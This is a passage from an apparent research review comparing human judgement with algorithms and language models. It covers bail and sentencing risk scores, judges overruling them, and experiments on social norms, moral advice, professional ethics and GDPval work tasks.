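The New York comparison could be misleading if judges care about something other than missed court dates, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues raise themselves. A judge might release a mother who will probably miss her hearing because jailing her would leave her children without care. Her release would count as a mistake by the algorithm's measure, although the judge predicted correctly and weighed the outcomes differently.

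The researchers could check some of these other aims. They found that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates and jailing while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. Every category of crime, including violent crime, also fell in the simulation. But the New York records do not include family circumstances, so nobody could use them to check whether judges were making exceptions for parents.

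*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) takes a more general approach, setting out conditions under which researchers can show that someone is predicting badly without knowing exactly what the person wants. In bail cases, the test assumes that a judge will tolerate a certain level of risk for a given kind of defendant. The judge may set that level anywhere and use any private information to estimate the risk. If the estimates are accurate, the average risk must be at or below that level among the defendants the judge releases, and at or above it among those the judge jails.

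Suppose a judge thinks jail does equal harm to all young defendants. Of the high-risk ones the judge releases, 40% miss court. Of the low-risk ones the judge jails, at most 25% would have missed court, as estimated from similar defendants who came before more lenient judges. The releases make sense only if the highest risk the judge will accept is at least 40%, and the jailings only if it is 25% or lower. No single limit fits both, so neither leniency, strictness nor private information can explain the decisions.

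In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied this test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in the New York data, a total of 243,118 cases. At least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes in using information that the algorithm also had. They treated defendants with high and low predicted risk too much alike. A statistical rule would have done at least as well as these judges did, under a range of views about how bad a missed court date is compared with time in jail.

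The 20% is a minimum, because the other judges' decisions were consistent with some combination of aims and private information, whether or not those judges had good reasons. The result also depends on an assumption about which facts can affect how much a judge minds jailing someone. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several versions, allowing the defendant's race, race and age, race and the seriousness of the charge, or none of these to matter. If judges also cared about family circumstances, some apparent mistakes might be deliberate. Without any such assumption, a researcher could justify any set of decisions by inventing suitable preferences, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in general terms. The data also predate New York's substantial changes to its bail law in 2019, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether the result would hold for decisions made since then.

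### Judges who overrule an algorithm

In practice, a judge usually sees the algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it. Meehl's book contains an early test of this arrangement. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students after interviewing each for 45 minutes to an hour. A formula that used two facts about each student had a smaller average error. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than the formula, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction before making their own, they still tended to do worse than the formula. Meehl thought it would take longer studies to find out whether some people could consistently beat a formula or whether the best were just lucky.

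Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city that was one of the first to give judges an algorithmic risk score. The judges often overruled the algorithm's recommendations in both directions. The researchers compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so a judge who overruled it only to release more people would not look worse for that. Chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so the researchers could use the records of judges who released different shares of similar defendants to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

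Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule. On average, the judges' decisions raised the share of defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%.

The successful judges were spread evenly from strict to lenient. They were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference seems to come from information that the algorithm lacked. When Angelova and colleagues built copies of the judges from recorded facts, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done, the successful judges did better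 than their copies and the unsuccessful ones did worse. New York's average result could therefore have hidden a few judges whose private information improved their decisions.

A survey gives some idea of what that information was. The better judges said they gave much more weight to a defendant's mental health, finances, and drug or alcohol problems. They were also more likely to require treatment or counselling as a condition of release. The weaker judges said they gave much more weight to demographic factors such as race. In their actual decisions, the weaker judges relied too heavily on whether a defendant had an address in another state, which predicts little, and too lightly on aggravating factors, which predict more. After hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants, which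 did not make their decisions more accurate. Angelova and colleagues call the evidence on what distinguishes the two groups suggestive, and judges may not decide the way they say they do.

According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, a model became better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting the unsuccessful judges' when researchers gave it extra facts from the case reports, such as homelessness and a court officer's recommendation. This fits the idea that the successful judges were using such facts consistently. It also means that part of their advantage came from information in documents that a machine could read.

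According to the review, people in later studies also often overruled AI recommendations. In a 2019 laboratory study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Meehl's counsellors, who worked with pencil and paper, had roughly the same result.

Research on doctors is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study of patients with an irregular heartbeat. It found that differences in how patients respond to treatment could not justify most departures from medical guidelines. But a 2022 study found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other people do, possibly because they know when a guideline does not apply. Someone who ignores a recommendation may be making an error or using expertise, and compliance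 rates do not show which.

### Outcomes that someone had to choose

Virginia courts began using risk scores to help decide sentences for serious crimes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study of the change by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants even when their scores were high. Judges also used the scores less over time, and the public safety gains the designers had expected did not appear.

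If preventing crime is the only aim, this leniency looks like a mistake, since young people had high scores because they were likely to reoffend. But many people think a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old for the same act. Youth can therefore be a reason for a longer sentence, because it signals risk, and also a reason for mercy. A judge could accept all the algorithm's predictions and still impose a shorter sentence than it recommends, and whether that is good judgement depends on what sentences are for.

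*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* makes a related case for leaving judges some discretion. If the data lack morally relevant information, people have a reason to want a judge who can look at the individual case. They may also want a judge who can overrule an algorithm when its data contain errors or the case is unusual, as in the broken-leg example. Angelova's results suggest that many judges would use this power badly if the only aim were to prevent missed court dates and new arrests. The results do not show how well judges use it for other aims.

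All these comparisons fixed the aim in advance. Researchers scored Minnesota's counsellors on first-term grades, though a college might also want to know who would enjoy studying there. Bail law specified what judges had to predict, and the algorithms' designers used the same target. The studies are therefore good evidence about the forecasts used in a value judgement. Simple formulas usually match or beat people with the same facts, and often people with more, when many similar cases have known outcomes. This is evidence against the claim that people and machines with the same context do about equally well, at least for repeated predictions of this kind.

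None of the formulas determined whether the outcome was worth predicting, or how much harm to accept to prevent it. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore gave two versions of their simulation. Two cities could accept the same predictions but use them differently, one to cut missed court dates by a quarter and the other to cut the number of people in jail by two-fifths.

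## Experiments in which people and language models judge the same situations

Researchers can't use a later event to check whether it was appropriate to laugh on a bus, as they can to check a prediction that a defendant will return to court. When they compare people with language models on such questions, they usually score the answers by how closely they agree with other people's, or ask people which answer is better. The person and the model typically read the same short description of a situation, so these experiments come fairly close to an equal-context comparison.

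### Everyday norms

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models know unwritten rules, using ratings of 555 scenarios. Each scenario combined one of 37 behaviours, such as crying, flirting or playing cards, with one of 15 situations, such as a church, a bus or a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans of varied age, politics and education each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

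In May 2025, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each scenario, and averaged its answers. They then calculated how far the model's estimates and each participant's own ratings were from the real averages. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 participants. The model could use decimals and the participants could not, but after the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers, it was still more accurate than 553 of them. In August, they repeated the test with three other models.

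| Model | Average error (points) | Participants beaten | Participants beaten after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

These models lacked the human-like body and the needs that Dreyfus thought necessary. Strimling and colleagues conclude that models can learn a great deal from text alone about how people expect one another to behave.

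The models also made some large mistakes. GPT-4.5 gave reading in church 2.7, while people gave it 6.4. The researchers suggest that the model took this to mean reading privately during a service, while participants thought of hymns and scripture. On the same item, Claude Sonnet 4 was 4.1 points too low, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.5 too low, and GPT-5 was 1.6 too high. Claude also underestimated reading in class by 5.7 points. All four models were between 2 and 3 points too harsh on mumbling at the movies. Mumbling is usually a fault, but in a cinema it may be the most considerate way to talk, which is the kind of reversal that particularists emphasise.

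The models tended to err in the same direction. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60, where 0 would mean their errors were unrelated. Checking one model's answer with another may therefore miss a mistake that both models make.

### What closeness to the average measures

The models predicted the average rating, while each participant said how appropriate the behaviour seemed to them. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but argue that someone who rates laughing at a job interview is mostly reporting a shared norm, so each rating is also an estimate of what people in general think. That is plausible for laughing at an interview, but less so for praying aloud on a bus, where people may know what others think and disagree with it.

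A judge can predict an average rating better than nearly everyone without judging better than anyone. Suppose five volunteers at the lunch club use the same scale to rate singing at the table and bringing a home-made nut cake. Only Eve knows that a guest has a severe nut allergy. A machine without information about the allergy predicts an average rating of 7 for both.

| Judge | Singing | Nut cake | Average distance from group average |
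|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Bob | 8 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Cath | 4 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Dev | 2 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Eve | 7 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Machine | 7 | 7 | 0.8 |
| Group average | 6 | 6.4 | |

The machine scores better than all five volunteers. It does well on singing partly because Ann and Dev have strong and opposite tastes, so both are far from the average, although neither has made a mistake. Only Eve's rating of the cake would keep the guest safe, but she comes last overall. If the machine were told about the allergy and rated the cake 0, its average distance would rise to 3.7, the same as Eve's.

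Few of Strimling's participants can have had special knowledge about drinking water in an elevator, so differences in taste and in how people use the scale probably helped the models more than people's ignorance of crucial facts did. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* makes the comparison fairer by asking both sides the same question. It uses the same 555 scenarios and compares six models with 320 people who also estimated the average. It reports that the models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers even when asked what the population thought.

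But the people made different mistakes. If one person guesses 2 points too high and another 2 points too low, their average is right, whereas the average of two models that are both 2 points too low is still 2 points too low. Combining guesses therefore improved people's accuracy greatly but hardly helped the models. Mixed groups of people and models did substantially better than either alone. So people collectively knew something about American norms that the models lacked, much as the doctors in Alur's study knew something that the bleeding score left out.

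### Norms in other countries

Models do much worse at estimating how norms differ between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 150 scenarios that more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated for their own society. The differences the models estimated between societies were on average less than half as large as the real ones.

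The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a particular behaviour. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averages across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. They did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the models identified the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. When the researchers named no country, three of the four models gave answers closest to their answers for the United States.

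Language models also stereotype the moral values of non-Western populations in predictable ways, according to UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*.

Eriksson and colleagues compared the models with people describing their own societies, so the result suggests that someone organising lunches for guests from several countries should ask the guests. It doesn't show that people in general know more than the models, because a typical American might do even worse than a model at guessing how Algerians and Saudis differ.

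### Moral explanations and advice

Other experiments ask people to judge the quality of a moral answer. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 68 students in an introductory philosophy course explain briefly why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Half the acts were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and half only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers picked the best student answer for each act and paired it with GPT-4's first answer.

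Then 286 American adults compared the pairs, and only seven guessed that a machine had written some of the answers. The participants answered ten questions about each pair, including which writer seemed more intelligent and which answer they agreed with more, and could state no preference. The researchers subtracted the number of times each participant chose the student from the number of times they chose GPT-4, so scores could range from −10 to 10.

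The median overall score was 1.4 in GPT-4's favour. Its lead was largest for intelligence, at 3, followed by rationality and agreement, at 2 each. GPT-4 also scored higher on virtue, fairness, trustworthiness and seeming the better person. Scores for compassion, bias and how emotional the answers seemed did not differ significantly.

The effect size was r = 0.64, which is conventionally considered large. It reflects how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4, but most leaned only slightly. For example, someone who chose GPT-4 five times and the student four times, with no preference once, would score only 1. The cases were also fairly easy, such as whether armed robbery is wrong.

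In the first study in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), 501 people rated moral explanations by a GPT model as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than explanations by ordinary people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes these differences as small. The second study compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Another 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column, and considered GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about as nuanced.

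An earlier study by Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, showed 404 people questions from ten advice columns. Participants preferred ChatGPT's replies, which they found more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'.

GPT-4o may have been trained on some of Appiah's columns, which makes its result harder to interpret. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by giving GPT-4 twenty dilemmas that appeared in the column after the model's release. Their 187 participants were MBA students, a panel of academics and clergy, and people recruited online. None of them knew who had written which advice.

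Participants who rated one piece of advice at a time found the two sources about equally useful. GPT-4's advice scored 0.08 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.30). Participants who saw both pieces of advice chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The figure was 60% for people recruited online, 56% for experts and 51% for MBA students. Only 11 experts took part in this comparison, too few to rule out a clear preference for either source. In a larger follow-up with 212 people recruited online, 54% preferred GPT-4's advice when they did not know its source. Telling people which advice came from a machine changes their choices, but that concerns trust more than the quality of the advice.

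The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to letting crowds decide such questions. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he argues that someone reading quickly may not appreciate an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time. The expert panel did not prefer Appiah's advice either, which partly answers this objection, but 17 people are too few to settle the matter.

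### Whether style explains the ratings

People may prefer the models' answers because they are better written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, makes this objection in its title. The original experiment offers some support. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. After learning that a machine had written half the answers, 70% of participants said the word choice had seemed different, and 70% mentioned length.

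Aharoni and colleagues accept that style may have influenced the ratings and that it may be impossible to separate fully from content. In the armed robbery case, the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, while GPT-4 called the robbery "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy". A participant might prefer GPT-4's answer because it sounds educated. But that answer also identifies something wrong with the robbery even if the victim is unharmed, which the word "hurt" captures less well.

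Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, making the styles more alike, which is one way to test the objection. GPT-4's lead was then too small to detect in the ratings, though it remained when people chose directly between the replies. This would be expected if style had produced much of the advantage that Dillion and colleagues found. However, the two studies also used different models and dilemmas, and style alone would not explain why GPT-4 still did about as well as a professional philosopher. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good.

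Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found evidence that complicates the objection. In *A moral Turing test*, they showed 153 people answers to moral dilemmas and practical questions, written by people or by two old GPT-3.5 models, and asked who had written each answer and whether they agreed with it. Length, typing errors and words such as "I" affected participants' guesses about who wrote an answer, but had no direct link to agreement. Participants also agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whoever had written them. A polished style could therefore reduce agreement with a model's answer if it made readers suspect that a machine wrote it.

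People in this experiment preferred human answers on the practical questions but the machines' answers on the hardest moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others. The preference on moral dilemmas was statistically significant for only one of the two models. Aharoni's participants had no reason to suspect a machine, so polished writing could have helped GPT-4 in that study. Style probably explains some of the models' popularity, but the evidence does not show that it explains all of it.

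### Similar verdicts, different views of people

A model can also reach a verdict similar to people's while attributing different motives to those involved. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and five models rated the doctor's character and likely motives from 1 to 6. The table below shows how much the average ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human ratings come from one of the study's two human samples.

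| Rating of the doctor | Change among 125 people | Range of changes among five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acting from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanting to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both judged that reporting the fraud reflected well on the doctor. But people were also more likely to suspect a grudge when the doctor reported it, and they did not think the doctor was more eager to help others. All five models rated the doctor who spoke up as more helpful. In four of the five, suspicion of a grudge was also less closely tied to ratings of the doctor's character than it was in people.

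The doctor is fictional, so no fact about their motives can show who was right. People may be too cynical, or models too charitable. The difference could still matter to a hospital manager who asks a model about a real complaint, because the model might not mention a grudge as a possible motive.

Models can also expect harsher reactions than people do. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared how models and people expected onlookers to react when someone broke a social norm. Open-weight models overestimated the onlookers' anger by up to 27% and their disgust by up to 16%. Closed models overestimated contempt by up to 18% when the onlookers were strangers or slight acquaintances. The models also expected onlookers to respond to the offence with action more often than people expected them to.

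Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 940 people and two OpenAI models rated 60 situations. Their ratings were highly correlated, but the models differed clearly from people in 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. Correlation doesn't measure this exaggeration. If people rate three acts 3, 5 and 7 and a model rates them 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is perfect, even though the model overstates how strongly people feel about two of them.

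Some differences are mistakes whatever one values. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that models tend to favour doing nothing, and to answer "no" more often than "yes" even when two questions describe logically identical choices. A model might, for example, answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet. The first of the experiments Dolan describes compared four models with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems of cooperation, according to PsyPost. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's verdict, though it would change few people's minds about whom to save.

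Other biases may come from people. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), several models' moral judgements disadvantaged men. In earlier experiments cited in the paper, people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman and punished women less. The models may have learned this tendency from human writing and exaggerated it, though the study could not confirm that.

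### Whether models notice what philosophers notice

MoReBench, the test of moral reasoning mentioned earlier, scores models' answers to dilemmas against checklists written by philosophers. Scoring well is hard because the models haven't seen the checklists, and a sensible answer can leave out some of the items. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write checklists too, so that the models and the philosophers did the same task.

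On a sample of 100 dilemmas, checklists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' checklists. The same models' ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%. In a further comparison of 11 models, points made only by the models outnumbered points made only by the philosophers by more than two to one. Zhu and Lazar conclude that earlier research underestimated the models' moral reasoning.

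The results for weaker models suggest a narrower conclusion, that listing plausible considerations seems to be fairly easy even for a model that handles them badly in a full answer. Four small models' checklists covered 81% to 86% of the philosophers' points, and Llama 3.1 8B beat the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the small models' ordinary answers scored only 54% to 58%. An AI system decided which points matched, and if it was lenient, it would have raised all the scores. It would also help to know how much of one philosopher's checklist another would cover. At the lunch club, a small model might well remind the trustees to ask about the funder's conditions, but that would not show that it could weigh lonely guests against a full hall.

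### What agreement and approval can show

The average is the right standard for someone who wants to know what other people think. A newcomer to the United States who wants to avoid offending anyone at a job interview should probably trust a good model over an American picked at random. In this case, the model has an advantage in predicting what people expect of one another, even when the model and the person are given the same question and description.

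But agreement with people cannot show that a machine judges better than they do. In Alabama in 1950, most white passengers would have called it inappropriate for a black passenger to sit at the front of a bus. A test that scored agreement with them would have given a lower score to a passenger who rightly rejected the rule.

Approval can sometimes show this, because readers may recognise a good argument they would not have thought of. If people who had thought hard about a dilemma regularly changed their minds after reading a model's advice, and still agreed with it months later, that would be some evidence that the model had seen something they had missed. One blind rating of a few paragraphs is much weaker evidence. It shows that readers like the advice as much as a columnist's, but they may like it because they overlook the same things as the adviser. For example, five trustees who have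 all forgotten the funder's letter could give top marks to a well-argued case for the website.

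## Experiments that bury, change or remove context

The experiments on everyday norms and moral advice mostly described each situation in a sentence or a paragraph that left out nearly everything that didn't matter. The lunch club's trustees have to find the funder's condition themselves, in one line of a folder that also contains menus, invoices and a long correspondence about the boiler. So some researchers have varied the context itself, for instance by hiding important facts among unimportant ones or by giving a model only part of its instructions.

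### Moral cases with irrelevant details

Moral sensitivity is the ability to notice which features of a situation matter morally. Kilov and colleagues argue that the usual test cases hardly test it. The writer of such a case includes only the details that matter, describes them in words such as "steal" or "lie", and usually ends with a choice between two actions. Readers also assume that a writer mentions things for a reason, so they expect every detail to count.

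The researchers ran two experiments to find out how much this helps language models. The first used 12 cases from published research, including the well-known one about Heinz, who cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife. Six language models answered questions about all 12 cases, and 22 lay people answered the same questions about three cases each. For each case, they listed up to five features that mattered, divided 100 points among them by importance, gave a reason for each feature, recommended an action, and named any further information that might be relevant.

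Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. They chose which answer was better at identifying what mattered, weighing it, giving reasons, reaching a clear conclusion and naming missing information. The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from the results of their matches. If one source of answers has the score a and another has the score b, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

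1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The researchers set the lay people's score to 0. A model that scored 0 would win half its comparisons with them, one that scored 0.33 would win 58%, and one that scored −0.35 would win 41%.

The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases, which the models could not have seen in training. The researchers removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. In one case, a volunteer for a cat rescue inspects a home that may take in a cat. It has rained recently, a train passes and dogs bark. Boxes and bags cover the floors. The three children are thin, have holes in their clothes and try to hug the visitor. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw. She tells him not to tell anyone else. The question is what he should do next, and the case never mentions neglect. Professional philosophers also answered these cases, and 586 new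 raters compared all the answers.

The table shows the models' scores for identifying what mattered and for weighing it. A dash means the difference from lay people was not statistically significant.

| Model | Identifying, published cases | Identifying, new cases | Weighing, published cases | Weighing, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | – | +0.28 | – |
| o1 | +0.24 | – | +0.25 | – |
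| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 | +0.18 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 | – | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | – |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five questions, and GPT-4o did better on four of them. On the new cases, three models were worse than lay people at identifying what mattered, and two of these were also worse at weighing it. But no model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The models therefore seem to have been weaker at picking out the important facts than at reasoning about them.

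The new cases differed from the published ones in several ways, so the irrelevant details may not explain the whole change. Some models may have done well on the published cases because they had seen them, or discussions of them, in training. The raters also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. A more decisive test would present the same case with and without the irrelevant details.

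In the first experiment, the researchers used what they thought was the best of four to six lay answers to each case, but used each model's first answer. The models were therefore competing against a good lay answer, not a typical one, which makes their results on the published cases more impressive and their results on the new cases less damning. This selection cannot easily explain why the models did worse on the new cases, because the researchers chose the lay answers in the same way both times. Writing style cannot easily explain it either. Raters may have liked or disliked the way models write, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, but the models presumably wrote in much the same way in both experiments.

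The philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the five questions, even though the researchers chose the best of three philosophers' answers to each case. Training in moral philosophy may not help people notice neglected children. But the raters were lay people, who may not have recognised the strengths of an expert's answer, and there were only 12 philosophers' answers to compare.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The second experiment compared seven groups or models with lay people on five questions. With 35 comparisons, one or two would usually pass the 5% threshold even if there were no real differences. DeepSeek's −0.14 could easily be one of these chance results, but Claude's −0.35 is much less likely to be, since its p-value was below 0.001.

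All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations. Three of them, GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3, showed no clear weakness on the new cases. The experiments are good evidence that a model can do well on standard moral cases and still be poor at noticing what matters, but weak evidence about how well current models notice it.

### The same value in different professions

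A judge who has noticed all the relevant facts still has to know what they require in a particular setting. In *CONTEXTADAPT*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) tested whether language models apply honesty, autonomy and confidentiality appropriately in medicine, law, finance and national security. They used 24 documents, mostly professional codes, to work out what each value requires in each field. They then wrote 107 scenarios, nearly all with a single correct answer according to those documents.

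Honesty requires different things of doctors and lawyers. A doctor must normally tell patients the truth, including about medical errors. The medical codes allow a narrow exception when the doctor believes that hearing the truth would seriously harm the patient, but the doctor must consult colleagues and may only postpone the news. A lawyer's first duty of honesty is to the court. Lawyers may not knowingly mislead the court, even to help a client, and on Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's reading of the codes, they have no equivalent duty to volunteer bad news to the client.

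In one pair of scenarios, a patient asks a doctor whether an operation will affect their return to a physically demanding job, and a client asks a solicitor about their chances at trial. In both cases, the honest answer is much worse than the person hopes, and the professional should give it. The doctor should have raised the subject even if the patient hadn't asked, whereas the solicitor owes an honest answer because the client asked and would otherwise have had no separate duty to bring it up.

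Twelve models answered each scenario ten times. Their actions scored 95.9% on average, with half marks for answers that were hedged or partly right, and the weakest model scored 90.8%. They gave the right professional justification much less often, in 46.1% of answers overall. Another 42.1% of answers appealed to the value in general terms, and 10.7% relied on ordinary moral intuition. Gemma 2 27B gave the right professional justification in 25.6% of its answers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in 76.9%.

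A model that tells both the patient and the client the truth "because honesty matters" gets both scenarios right, but that reason would not help it distinguish them if nobody had asked. However, the models may have left out professional rules they could have cited. An answer got credit for a professional justification only if it named or clearly paraphrased a specific professional rule, which the instructions never asked for. Many good doctors would also just say that the patient deserves to know.

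Scenarios about exceptions test more directly whether the models understand when a rule stops applying. In one, a solicitor's client is unconscious in hospital and an uncontroversial document is due in court today, so the solicitor should file it without instructions. In another, the client has missed two calls and there is no deadline, so the solicitor should keep trying to reach them. Across the relevant answers, models failed to apply an exception 3.5% of the time and wrongly applied one 1.3% of the time. A system that had learned only each profession's usual rule would have missed the exceptions much more often.

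### Raising the stakes without changing the rule

Judging well also means ignoring facts that don't change the right answer. In a second experiment, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote low-stakes and high-stakes versions of the same scenarios, with the professional codes requiring the same thing in both. The models scored 93.7% when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low. Naming the profession instead of leaving the model to infer it made almost no difference (89.1% and 88.1%).

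Some changes were much larger than the average. When a doctor had withheld information with serious consequences, Llama 3.1 70B took the appropriate action 100% of the time. When the consequences were minor, it did so only 8.8% of the time, although the duty to tell the patient was the same. But for medical confidentiality, where the doctor should have kept the information private in both versions, ten of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30.0%. Both results suggest that models become more likely to disclose information as the situation gets more serious, whether or not they should.

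This tendency is understandable, because seriousness often matters. The medical codes allow a doctor to break confidentiality to prevent serious harm, so a model that has learned to disclose more as the danger grows is partly right. Its mistake is to give weight to danger below the level at which the codes allow disclosure. The problem was also far from universal. In 101 of the 144 combinations of model, profession and value studied, the difference between high and low stakes was 20 points or less.

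Neither experiment had human participants, so the results cannot show whether models adapt values to their setting better or worse than professionals do. A busy doctor might also be less likely to admit a trivial error than a serious one. No doctor, lawyer or other professional independently checked the researchers' reading of the codes.

Three of the 12 tested language models also graded the answers, without being told which model had written each one. They mostly agreed about the actions, and the overall difference between high and low stakes was similar whichever grader the researchers relied on. They agreed less about justifications: one found the right professional justification in 28.9% of answers, while the other two each found it in about half. In one group of national security scenarios, the gap between high and low stakes was 78 points according to the panel's verdicts, but one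 grader found no gap. The high score for actions is therefore more reliable than the exact figures for justifications.

### Paid work with full instructions

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared models with people on tasks from ordinary jobs. They asked professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and journalists, to turn their own work into tasks for others. The professionals averaged 14 years of experience. Each task is a request, often with files attached, for a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. An average task takes a professional about seven hours.

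For the main comparison, other professionals from the same occupation read the requests for 220 of the tasks and ranked unlabelled work by models and people. Each comparison took over an hour on average. They considered accuracy as well as structure, style and relevance, which are partly matters of taste. Two experts comparing the same two pieces of work agreed 71% of the time.

The best model in 2025 was Claude Opus 4.1. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, published in April 2026, gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures include ties, so experts preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's in about 15% of comparisons.

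GDPval comes close to comparing people and models with equal context. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, a reviewer from the same occupation confirmed that another professional could complete each task with the context provided. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reports that the professionals who wrote the tasks also produced the human work. This may have given them an advantage, because someone who turns a real job into a task may remember what the client wanted. But the experts comparing the results didn't have that information, so it helped only if it made the work visibly better. The comparison also wasn't perfectly blind, because experts could sometimes recognise a model's style, and one model occasionally mentioned its own name.

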